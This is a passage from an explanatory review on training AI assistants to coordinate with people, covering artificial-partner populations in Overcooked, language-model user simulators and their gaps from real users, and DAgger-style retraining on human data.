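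## Can training with many artificial partners replace data from people?

Recordings of two people cooking contain few of the situations that an assistant creates, but an artificial partner can act in any situation that a simulator can produce. Some researchers therefore train an assistant with many artificial partners and no human recordings. They aim for *zero-shot coordination*, which means working well with a partner the assistant did not train with. They expect that an assistant with enough varied practice will cope with a person as it does with any other new partner. The objection is that people have quirks that artificial partners are unlikely to share, such as avoiding onions or stopping to watch the robot, and that researchers can learn which quirks are common only from data on people.

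An artificial partner is itself a human model, built from assumptions instead of recordings. The assistant π trains with K such models, h₁ to h_K, and maximises its average score:

(1/K) Σₖ J(π, hₖ).

The return-error bound for clones also shows what this population has to contain. If the reward at each of T steps lies between 0 and 1, the assistant's score with a real person is at least

J(π, hₖ) − T · Σₜ E[ Dₖ(sₜ) ],

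where Dₖ is the distance between the person and partner k, averaged over the states that the person and the assistant reach together. A single partner is enough if it acts like the person in those states and the assistant does well with it. A larger population makes such a partner more likely but cannot guarantee one. A high average doesn't guarantee that the assistant does well with every partner either. If it serves ten soups with each of 95 partners and none with the 96th, its average is still 9.9.

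### Partners with different habits and skills

The best agent in the study by Strouse and colleagues came from a method they call *fictitious co-play*:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from different random starting weights. Because they train separately, they can settle on different habits, such as going round the kitchen in opposite directions.
2. Keep three versions of each agent: one from before training, one from the point where it reached half its final score, and one from the end. This gives 96 partners, from beginners to experts.
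3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent with a random selection of them. The partners can't learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

Including unskilled partners in training made a large difference. When Strouse and colleagues trained an agent with only fully trained partners, its deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a model trained to imitate human players, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner.

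The 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games. They delivered more dishes with the fictitious co-play agent than with the self-play, population-trained or clone-trained agents (p < 0.001 for each comparison), and preferred it to all three. This may be because people stood still for much of the game, which fully trained agents rarely do, so an agent trained only with experts had little practice with such a partner. Consistent with this, the fictitious co-play agent moved more than the others in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. It also used both pots about as evenly as people did.

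The study is good evidence that an assistant can do well without human data, but its comparison between artificial partners and a clone of human players was uneven. One agent trained with 96 partners and the other with a single clone, so the first agent's advantage may have come from the number of partners. The clone had also learned from about 6,000 examples per kitchen, roughly a third of what each clone had in the 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues, and it played poorly in two of the five kitchens. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human-like play.

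### Partners who want something else

All 96 partners had trained to score points in the same game, and partners trained this way can miss things that people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a kitchen where players can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are further away. Every partner in a fictitious co-play population learned to cook only onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the assistant trained with these partners added onions, which made the soup worthless.

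Their remedy, *hidden-utility self-play*, gives some partners a private reward. The designer lists events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the program draws a random weight for each. A partner's private reward is

R_w = Σⱼ wⱼ φⱼ,

where φⱼ is 1 when event j happens and 0 otherwise. The partner learns to maximise this reward while its teammate learns to maximise the game score. A partner with a large weight on tomatoes, for example, keeps fetching them even though onions would earn more. The program then discards partners whose event counts are too similar, adds partners trained for the normal score, and trains the assistant with the resulting pool of 36.

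Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, there is a private reward that makes it optimal. This result means little by itself, because a reward that is always zero makes every way of playing optimal. In practice, the method covers the preferences that the designer's list of events can express and that the random weights produce. The theorem also excludes people who change their behaviour in response to the assistant, so it doesn't address concept shift.

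Sixty volunteers tested the method, 12 in each of five kitchens. They first played freely and ranked the agents by how much they helped, then tried to score as high as possible. They clearly preferred the agent trained with hidden rewards. The extra partners helped most where people had more than one sensible way to play. In the tomato kitchen, this agent correctly added a tomato to an unfinished tomato soup 1.41 times per game on average, which none of the other agents ever did. In another kitchen with several recipes, teams scored 383 points with this agent and at most 324 with the others. In two of the three onion-only kitchens, the agents scored about the same.

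### Generated partners and the return of human data

A population of separate agents has gaps between its members. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, fill the gaps with a model that can produce new partners. An encoder network compresses a player's style in a recorded game into a short list of numbers z. A decoder network then predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. Training maximises

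E( Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, game so far) ) − β · KL( q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I) ).

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, that keeps the encoder's values of z close to a standard normal distribution. This lets the program draw a new z from that distribution for each of the assistant's training games, and the decoder then plays as a partner with the style that z represents.

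A generated partner differs from a plain clone when people have consistent habits. Suppose half of all cooks always go clockwise and half anticlockwise. A clone that receives only the current state picks a direction at random whenever it returns to the same spot. A generated partner can keep one direction for the whole game, so the assistant can learn that habit.

The recordings can come from people or from artificial agents. Liang and colleagues also combine the two. They train the model on a lot of artificial play, encode a small number of human games, and sample new partners near the average z of those games. This worked better than training the model only on the human games, because a model trained on so little data easily ended up in unfamiliar situations, where it became unreliable.

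Liang and colleagues found in tests with people that generated partners improved the assistant whether the recordings came from humans or from artificial agents. Contrary to earlier results, human data led to better performance than artificial data, especially in a new and more complex kitchen. This is the most direct evidence against replacing human data completely. It also suggests that a developer may need only enough human data to choose among artificial partners.

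Generated partners did less well in a small study by another group. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue that variety is not enough when a team must complete a long chain of steps before it earns any points. Their method also rewards agents for actions that make a teammate more likely to follow up usefully. The assistant then earns a bonus when the team's play becomes more like that of the best training teams. Ten individuals and ten pairs, 30 people in all, played with three kinds of agent in turn.

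In the kitchen with the longest chain, single players scored 251 with the new agent, 217 with an agent trained with a population rewarded for unusual actions, and 174 with an agent trained with partners generated from such a population. The new agent was significantly better in 4 of 12 planned comparisons across kitchens and team sizes. With ten people or pairs in each comparison, the study could detect only large effects. The generated partners also came only from artificial play, so the result is not evidence against using human recordings.

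### Changing the kitchen as well

Fictitious co-play varies the partners but normally keeps the kitchen fixed, even though an assistant is often useful because it changes the kitchen. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead train an agent only with copies of itself, but in randomly generated kitchens.

The first test of the idea was a small game in which two players must go to different goals. Players trained by self-play on one map learned a fixed choice of who goes where, and failed with partners who had learned the opposite. Players trained by fictitious co-play did better with new partners but failed when the starting positions and goals moved. Players trained on many maps scored 0.931 with new partners on a map they had never seen, compared with 0.955 for perfect play. A fixed rule such as "I always go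 up" doesn't work when the goals keep moving, so the agent has to take account of where its partner is.

Jha and colleagues wrote a generator for Overcooked that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. In their study with people, the agent trained across many kitchens outscored agents trained with a population of artificial partners, and participants rated it above all the alternatives. As with fictitious co-play, training required no recordings of people.

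Varying the environment doesn't remove every arbitrary habit, though. Zhang and colleagues tested the same approach in a foraging game where two agents earn a reward only if they both go to the same one of two places. Agents trained across many maps coped with new maps but did worse with new partners, since nothing about a map tells them which place the other will choose. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined both kinds of variety in two stages:

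1. Train six partners by self-play across randomly generated kitchens, and keep early, middle and late versions of each.
2. Freeze these partners and train the assistant with them, again across generated kitchens. The assistant also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do.

Jha and colleagues had tried combining varied kitchens with varied partners but had not got good results with standard networks. Zhang and colleagues found that their assistant did clearly worse without the prediction task. In the foraging game, the full assistant earned about twice as much as an agent trained only on varied maps when both the places and the partner were new.

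The 73 participants each worked in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, and played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. The new assistant scored significantly higher than all the others. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating, and felt it got in their way less. Four of the other agents had trained in the kitchen where they were tested, while the new assistant had trained in neither. Its internal state also roughly indicated how skilled its human partner was.

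The difference was larger in 100 other generated kitchens that none of the agents had seen. Agents trained in a single kitchen, including those from fictitious co-play, failed there, which shows that practice with varied partners in one kitchen does not prepare an agent for another. The new assistant still did better than the agent trained by self-play across kitchens. However, both partners in these games were artificial, so the study does not show how well people and the new assistant would do together in those kitchens.

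### Which differences between partners matter?

A population of artificial partners can look varied and still lack what the assistant needs. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in several populations differed in their choice of actions. The most varied population scored 0.429 and their own scored 0.299, yet the assistant trained with their population did better with people.

One possible explanation, from *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), is that two cooks can take different routes through the kitchen while both only carry onions. In the paper's experiments, the partners from self-play and fictitious co-play mostly fetched onions. An assistant trained with them almost never had to fetch one itself, and when it was paired with new partners who left that job to it, the team scored nothing.

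Teiletche and colleagues instead had a language model describe different ways of playing and write a partner program for each. An assistant trained with eight copies of one partner, or four copies each of two, failed completely with at least one of the four test partners. With three or more different training partners, its worst result improved sharply on average but still varied greatly between runs. The test partners were all scripted, and the researchers say a study with people is still necessary.

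Varied partners can also come from closing off parts of the kitchen. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, choose a state and train partners with the reward

r̃ = r − α if the next state is the blocked one, and r̃ = r otherwise.

A partner that loses points for using one side of the kitchen learns to work from the other. The penalty also applies to nearby states, but the program gradually stops penalising states that are essential to the task, such as picking up a plate. The assistant receives no penalty and no information about which states are penalised. It trains partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself.

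The table gives average scores when separately trained agents of the same kind play together.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | Varied kitchens | Blocked states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

Blocking achieved this with 30 million training steps, while the agents trained in varied kitchens took 3 billion. Those agents may have been at a disadvantage if they had not practised in the test kitchens, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Kang and colleagues also tuned their method's settings for each environment.

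They then had 40 people play one-minute games without telling them which method had produced their partner. The agent trained with blocked partners scored highest in all five standard kitchens. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and participants gave it the highest rating for smooth teamwork. Zhang and colleagues did not include this agent in their later study, so it is unclear which of the two approaches works better with people.

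Coding agents may make a large population of artificial partners unnecessary. Chirra and colleagues had language models write policies, which worked well together even when different models had written them. Their closest test to play with people was in the card game Hanabi, where they used bots trained on human games and another bot that follows conventions popular among human players. With the convention-following bot, policies written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.9 points without instructions and 20.3 when the model had a written description of the conventions. That bot scores 21.1 with a copy of itself.

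These methods still rely on human data. A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, and the Hanabi conventions directly describe how people play. Such descriptions may be an easy substitute for recordings when people can explain what they do. They are less likely to cover habits that people do not notice, or reactions to a kind of help that nobody has yet received.

### Testing for rare failures

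Developers can learn little about rare situations from average scores. Suppose the plates end up in an odd place in one game out of 200, and the team loses 100 points because the agent stops working. The average falls by only half a point, so a developer would probably not notice.

Knott and colleagues therefore modelled their hand-designed situations on unit tests, which programmers use to check one small part of a program at a time. Some tests start with the kitchen in an unusual state, some use an unusual partner, and others also require the agent to remember what its partner did earlier. No agent they tested scored above 65%.

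The tests showed a benefit from varied starting states that did not appear in whole-game scores. Training with several clones instead of one also helped agents work with unfamiliar partners.

The tests cover only situations the designers thought of, so there may be no test for what happens when an assistant rearranges the kitchen in a new way. Still, a test for misplaced plates would have caught the failure that Gessler and colleagues later found by hand in the 2019 agents.

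### The clones that remain in the tests

Methods that need no human data for training often still use it for testing. The cloned proxy that Carroll and colleagues introduced in 2019 became a standard test partner. Strouse and colleagues built their own version, and Yu and colleagues reused the original clones. Agents from *PECAN* (2023), another method based on varied partners, played with a cloned proxy before they played with people. Kang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both tested with clones in 2026. Zhang and colleagues fitted theirs to the 2019 recordings, which contain no responses to any of the new assistants.

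Sometimes the same agent scores best with both the proxy and people, as in the studies by Strouse, Kang and Zhang and their colleagues. Yu and colleagues found an exception in the Counter Circuit kitchen. With the clones, the agent trained with hidden rewards scored about 107, slightly less than the 109 to 111 of its strongest rival. With people, it did significantly better than all its rivals, partly because it had learned to pass onions across the counter. A developer who relied on the clones would have had no reason to choose it. Yu and colleagues also found that the clones' games covered only a narrow part of the range of human play.

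Two of the studies with people, by Strouse and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues, compared agents trained on human recordings with agents trained without them, and reached opposite conclusions. The studies by Yu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Sheng and Paleja compared only agents trained without human recordings, so they show which kinds of variety among artificial partners help, but not whether human data would have helped more.

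### Assistants that change more than a kitchen

An Overcooked agent can leave plates on counters or block a corridor, but it cannot move the walls, bring in new equipment or change what the person is trying to do. The generated kitchens are limited too. The generator by Jha and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues also used, takes its walls from the five standard layouts, moves the pots, ingredients and serving counters, and rotates the result, but the recipe and the goal stay the same. Even these changes were enough to make agents trained in one kitchen fail.

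Gessler and colleagues conclude from their experiment with varied starts that the original Overcooked is not a suitable benchmark for zero-shot coordination. In their harder kitchens, pairs of separately trained fictitious co-play agents averaged between 1 and 46 points, depending on the kitchen. In the study by Chirra and colleagues, the policies written by the four main language models averaged at least 120 in every kitchen. That is a large improvement on tasks that training with varied partners had not solved, but people have yet to play with these policies.

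A more capable assistant could also change the person's task. Suppose a kitchen robot learns to make the soup without help. The cook might start another dish, check the robot's work, or leave the room. An artificial partner trained to earn points for soup will do none of these unless they lead to more soup. Hidden rewards could produce some of these behaviours, but only if the designer has included the relevant events and the simulator has another dish to cook. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward and may produce poor partners if that reward does not match how people approach the task.

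## Do language models that play the user have the same weakness?

Many developers use language models as user simulators to train and test chat assistants, because a language model can type anything a person might, whereas an artificial cook can do only what the kitchen simulator allows. A user simulator can reply fluently to anything the assistant does, but the reply may be unlike a person's. Studies that gave the same assistant to people and to simulators found clear differences in how the two groups behaved and how often the assistant succeeded.

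### How a simulated user works

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o-mini as the user. For writing tasks, the procedure was as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini receives a finished article, which represents what the user wants, and instructions for playing the user. They tell it to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and mention personal preferences. The assistant does not see the article.
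2. The two models converse. Before each message, the simulator notes what the assistant has produced so far and what is still missing. It ends the conversation when it is satisfied or decides that the assistant cannot help.
3. A program compares the resulting document with the article, and another language model rates how engaging the assistant was. Long conversations lose points.
4. Training makes the assistant more likely to give replies that lead to high scores.

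To judge a single reply m, the researchers let the simulated conversation continue for up to two more turns, several times over, and average the scores:

value of m = E( score of the conversation so far, followed by m and a simulated continuation ).

Scoring replies by their value over several turns can favour asking questions. In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained assistant wrote code at once, but the code also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not asked for. The trained assistant first asked what the user needed. A judge that looked only at the immediate reply rated the code higher, but the question scored higher over several turns because the simulated user's answer led to a correct program. The score therefore depends on how the simulator answers. If simulated users answer every question patiently and real users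 don't, the assistant will learn to ask too many questions.

### What comes from people and what comes from the prompt

GPT-4o-mini was trained on a great deal of human writing, but its developer then trained it to be a helpful assistant. How it imitates users depends on the prompt and on whatever its general training included about them. The designer decides in the prompt that users are vague and make typing errors, so a prompted simulator is partly a hand-built human model.

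The alternative is to train a model on what users actually wrote. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, used about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o summarised each user's goal in general terms. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B to predict each user message, or a marker showing that the user had left, by maximising

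Σₜ log p( uₜ | goal, u₁, a₁, …, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁ ),

where u stands for the user's messages and a for the assistant's. This is behaviour cloning with text, where the state is the goal and the conversation so far.

Naous and colleagues compared the resulting model, UserLM-8B, with GPT-4o prompted to play a user.

| | GPT-4o with a prompt | UserLM-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
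| Accuracy in ending conversations when people did (F1 score, out of 100) | 1 | 64 | – |
| Stays in the user's role | 39% | 94% | – |
| Keeps its goal when the assistant suggests another | 71% | 95% | – |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 3% | 80% | 90% |

In the role-keeping test, the simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it did not know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, dropped that role and tried to answer the question in 61% of cases. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did this in only 20%, so a stronger assistant is not necessarily a better simulated user. Naous and colleagues also got better results when they started from a Llama model without assistant training.

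### Where distribution shift enters

The assistant writes about half of the conversation that a cloned user responds to. Suh and colleagues also trained their simulator on WildChat, using conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. When they used it to train a new assistant, a real user's message opened each conversation. After that, the simulator was responding to text that no recorded user had seen. They warn that, as training changes the assistant, conversations may move further from the recordings and the simulator's replies may become less realistic. The simulator also sometimes repeated its previous message, so they added a rule that made it retry with more randomness. Carroll and colleagues had needed a similar rule for Overcooked clones that got stuck.

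To see whether newer data would change the result, Suh and colleagues trained a second simulator on later WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, and used it only for testing. The assistant trained with the older simulator scored 82.8 out of 100 with the new one, compared with 76.8 for the best assistant trained with a prompted simulator. So the older data were still useful after a change of models. But both data sets consisted of ordinary chats, and both simulators were built with the same method.

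A change of task caused UserLM-8B more trouble. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had it play a customer who needs help with an order or a flight. It sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. It also gave 4.8 order numbers and similar identifiers per message, while people gave 2.6. Zhou and colleagues attribute these problems to its limited ability to follow complicated instructions, so the model's small size may matter as well as the unfamiliar task.

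Concept shift can occur too. As people learn what assistants can do, they may write longer requests, check less of the work or stop explaining things. A simulator trained on conversations from 2023 will still reproduce that year's habits, even in situations that appear many times in its training data.

A related experiment suggests that language models have particular trouble with unfamiliar conversation partners. Li, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, trained Qwen and Llama models to play characters in conversation with users. The users in the training data had English-language profiles, while those in one of the tests had German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese or Korean backgrounds. The models' replies, as judged by other language models, got worse as the users became less like those in training, and this change posed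 a greater risk than unfamiliar characters or longer conversations. The models played characters rather than users, but a user simulator faces the same kind of change whenever its assistant is replaced by a new one.

### Simulated and real customers

Zhou and colleagues used τ-bench for the largest of these comparisons. In this test, a customer asks an agent to make changes such as returning a product or rebooking a flight, and a program then checks whether the shop's or airline's database is in the correct state. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

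The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%. These simulators were easier to help because they gave complete information early and stayed polite when something went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Polite phrases appeared in 49% of GPT-4o's messages and 15% of people's. The researchers combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into a score out of 100 for similarity to people. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the models with 76.0, and GPT-5.1 scored 73.5. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

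A simulator that makes the agent fail more often is not necessarily more realistic. GPT-5.2 succeeded less often with UserLM-8B and the three other models built for user simulation or human-like behaviour than it did with people, yet three of those four models had lower similarity scores than nearly all the general-purpose models in the main comparison. Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o, as an assistant on maths and coding tasks, scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. They regard the lower figure as more realistic, but no human users did the tasks for comparison. UserLM-8B also left out more of the necessary information and often added demands of its own, such as forbidding a standard function.

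In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulation underestimated an agent's success with real people on some tasks and overestimated it on others. They used GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer, and chose 18 τ-bench shopping tasks, three at each of six levels of simulated success from 0% to 100%. They recruited about 40 people for most of their nine groups, which differed by country, age or dialect. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

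Chance probably explains part of the first difference. Seshadri and colleagues estimated each task's difficulty from only five runs with the simulator. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some tasks at the 0% level probably had a true success rate above zero. This kind of chance is less likely to explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, although that figure comes from only three tasks.

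It also doesn't explain the differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a simulator with one success rate per task cannot be right for both groups. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The average difference between simulated and real success at each difficulty level was 11.7 percentage points for Standard American English and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English.

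The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% and 24.5% of them respectively, and the user alone in 40.0% and 62.2%. A developer who looked only at the simulated failures would therefore work on the agent's mistakes and miss many of the misunderstandings that occur with people.

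The participants in both studies played customers by following written instructions, and some of their mistakes may have come from misreading a goal that was not their own. Real customers know what they want better, but they may also get angrier when they don't get it. The gap between simulators and real customers may therefore be larger or smaller than the one these studies measured.

Better prompts do not reliably close the gap. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a more realistic personality for GPT-5-mini and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success telling simulators to be less polite, which reduced the error for some of the worst-predicted groups.

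### Ratings from simulated users

A simulator can also supply the reward by rating the assistant. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate conversations that people had just had with the agent. Its ratings were higher than the participants' by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall quality. Training an assistant on such ratings would do little to correct a manner that people find robotic.

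The benchmark's automatic check is not a good substitute for people's judgment either. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures. In some of these, the agent may have correctly refused a request that the rules did not allow.

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence in favour of simulated ratings. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for maths tutoring or writing. GPT-4o then played these users, with a profile of each person's knowledge, preferences and writing style. For tutoring, they compared average human and simulator-based ratings for each assistant at three levels of difficulty. The rank correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order, compared with 0.61 without the profiles. For writing, the profiles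 raised it from 0.55 to 0.70. Simulation cost less than 3% as much as the study with people.

These results show that simulated users can help choose between assistants even when their behaviour is not fully realistic. If every assistant's score is five points too high, the ranking stays the same. But Dou and colleagues extracted each profile, including the range of message lengths, from the conversation they wanted to reproduce. A developer with a new assistant has no such conversation yet. They then ranked 18 assistants with profiles from people who had used older models. GPT-5 came first, but the comparison with human ratings covers only the nine older assistants.

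### Do people benefit from assistants trained this way?

Wu and colleagues tested their assistant with 201 people, who each wrote a document with one of three assistants. People who used the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than people who used the untrained Llama 3.1 8B. They rated their document 9 or 10 in 56.9% of cases, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. Prompting the untrained model to ask more questions did not save time, partly because it often asked unnecessary ones.

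This seems to conflict with the result from Suh and colleagues, whose participants did not prefer an assistant trained with a prompted user over an untrained one. The two simulators had nearly the same instructions, because Suh and colleagues copied theirs from Wu and colleagues. But Wu and colleagues gave the simulator a complete article as its goal, while Suh and colleagues gave it only a short summary. The reward differed too, since Wu and colleagues directly rewarded engaging conversation and success at the task. Suh and colleagues also used smaller assistants, based on Qwen2.5 3B. These studies don't show which difference mattered. Asking what someone wants is probably useful with almost any user who hasn't explained it fully, so an assistant may be able to learn to do so even from an unrealistic simulator.

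Suh and colleagues give clearer evidence about the choice of simulator, because they varied nothing else. In their study with people, the assistant trained with the cloned user won 57.3% of direct comparisons with the one trained with a prompted user. They also tested the assistants on 1,024 real conversations held out from training, with other language models as judges. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one.

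| Simulated user in training | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Prompted | 55.4% |
| Prompted, with a real opening message | 59.9% |
| Prompted, with a real opening message and varied personalities | 61.3% |
| Cloned from real users' messages | 68.4% |

The difference grew as conversations went on. Both assistants scored lower in later turns with the cloned user, but the one trained with a prompted user declined faster. Its training had not prepared it for difficult follow-up messages, and Suh and colleagues compare the decline to compounding error.

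### Does broad pretraining solve the problem?

Broad pretraining helps most when developers combine it with data from users. Suh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to imitate users. Assistants trained with these simulators beat the untrained assistant in 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the real conversations, respectively. When the simulators were only prompted, switching from Qwen2.5 14B to the stronger Qwen3 32B did not significantly raise the win rate (61.3% and 63.3%). Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic users.

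Results by Naous and colleagues show that a cloned user can keep its advantage with new people. On WildChat conversations left out of training, UserLM-8B had a cross-entropy of 1.47 per token (a word or part of one), compared with 3.06 for a prompted Llama 3 8B. On PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, the figures were 2.00 and 3.59. Both models got worse by about 0.5, which suggests that PRISM is harder to predict and that UserLM-8B lost little or none of its lead. However, the same model performed poorly as the simulated customer in τ-bench, so predicting chat messages accurately does not guarantee useful behaviour in another task.

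*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., *Nature*, 2025) presents Centaur, a broader attempt to learn how people behave. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Centaur predicted new participants' behaviour better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment. It also predicted behaviour better than the original Llama did when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task, added a third option to a choice between two, or tested logical reasoning, which was missing from the training data.

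Critics doubt that these predictions reflect an understanding of the tasks. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to always choose the same answer, and Centaur often still predicted the participants' original choices. Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, far more than any ordinary participant. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova and colleagues let Centaur make a whole series of choices by itself and found systematic differences from human behaviour. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like results from such simulations in a few tasks in their original paper.

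The disagreement matters for assistants because a user simulator also has to act by itself. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from that person's real earlier choices, which keep its predictions close to human behaviour. A simulated user has only its own earlier messages and the assistant's replies to work from. Centaur's success on altered tasks also does not show that it could predict responses to a new kind of help, because no AI assistant changed the participants' situation in the way a helpful one would.

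Pretraining therefore reduces the problem, but it also makes the remaining errors harder to notice. A behaviour-cloned Overcooked player in an unfamiliar kitchen may walk into a counter until time runs out, which any developer can see. A language model in an unfamiliar conversation usually still writes sensible messages, so the developer has to compare them with real people's messages to notice that the simulated user is too patient or too well informed.

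Suh and colleagues suggest limiting these errors by starting each simulated conversation from the middle of a real one and continuing it for only a few turns. The simulator then has less time to drift away from human behaviour. But an assistant trained on one or two turns at a time may not learn to ask a question whose benefit comes much later.

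## Does retraining on people who use the assistant solve the problem?

Retraining on people who use the assistant solves part of the problem. If the developer records cooks working with the robot and refits the human model to those recordings, the model gets better in the states that the robot brings about, but not in those the robot avoids. The cooks may also change their behaviour again once the retrained robot arrives.

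### Data aggregation

Ross and colleagues developed data aggregation for imitation learning and named their algorithm DAgger. To teach a program to drive, it works like this:

1. A human expert drives, and the developer fits a clone to the recorded states and actions.
2. The clone drives, and the expert gives the right action for each state it reaches.
3. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and fits a new clone to the whole collection.
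4. The developer repeats steps 2 and 3 for several rounds and keeps the clone that does best in validation.

In one experiment, the program steered a kart in a racing game, with one lap of about 1,000 examples per round. More laps by the expert did not improve ordinary cloning, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of data aggregation, the kart never fell off the track.

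The theorem concerns a clone's error in the states that it reaches itself. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to the length T of a run, at least one of the clones has an error of at most

ε_N + (a term of order 1/T),

where ε_N is the error of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, on the data from all N rounds. In the proof, each round tests a clone that the developer has fitted only to earlier rounds. For suitable loss functions, the average error in these tests approaches ε_N as the rounds go on, and at least one clone must do as well as the average. The result assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex loss, which means one that curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. Neural networks generally don't meet the second condition.

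### Applying it to a human model

With an assistant, the developer learns a model of the person and then trains the assistant against it. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended data aggregation to this kind of problem, where a program learns how a system behaves and then computes the best way to control it. The cook can be treated as the unknown part of the system:

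1. Record people cooking together, fit a human model and train the robot with it.
2. Let the robot work with real cooks and record what they do.
3. Refit the human model to all the recordings so far.
4. Retrain the robot with the new model and return to step 2.

The recordings are easier to get than in the driving example because the cook is already there cooking. They also contain more of the states that were rare in the original data. In the earlier kitchen example, only 360 of the 36,000 recorded moments had a rearranged kitchen. If the robot keeps the kitchen rearranged 60% of the time, another 36,000 moments add 21,600 more of these, which reduces the sampling error in those states to about an eighth of what it was.

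Ross and Bagnell add a step that is easy to leave out. Only half of their data in each round comes from running the latest controller. The other half comes from exploration, for example from recordings of an expert or from deliberately varied actions. Their bound shows why. For any alternative assistant π′, the learned assistant falls short of π′ by at most

(planning error) + c(π′) · H · (model error),

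where H is a constant that grows with the length of the task, and c(π′) is the largest ratio between how often π′ reaches a state and action and how often the exploration data include them. If a developer fits the model only once, the bound also contains such a ratio for the learned assistant itself. Repeated rounds remove that second ratio, because the robot's own states are now in the data. They do not remove c(π′). If a better robot would lay out plates and nobody has ever recorded cooks with plates laid out for them, c(π′) is infinite.

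Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter. Their controller learned to hover and to fly a circling manoeuvre, and did better than one based on a single batch of data. An older method that used the expert's flights only in the first round improved at first and then stopped improving. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of exploration in later rounds.

### When people change between rounds

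Cooks may change their behaviour between rounds, unlike the helicopter, which obeys the same physics throughout, and the driving expert of Ross and colleagues, who follows one fixed policy. In the earlier example of concept shift, cooks stopped fetching plates for a nearly finished soup because the robot always did it. Suppose the share who fetch one falls from 80% to 10%. A model refitted on 1,000 examples of this state from before the change and 1,000 from after it predicts 45%. Any single prediction differs from the two true probabilities by at least 0.35 on average, so ε_N stays large and the guarantee is of little use.

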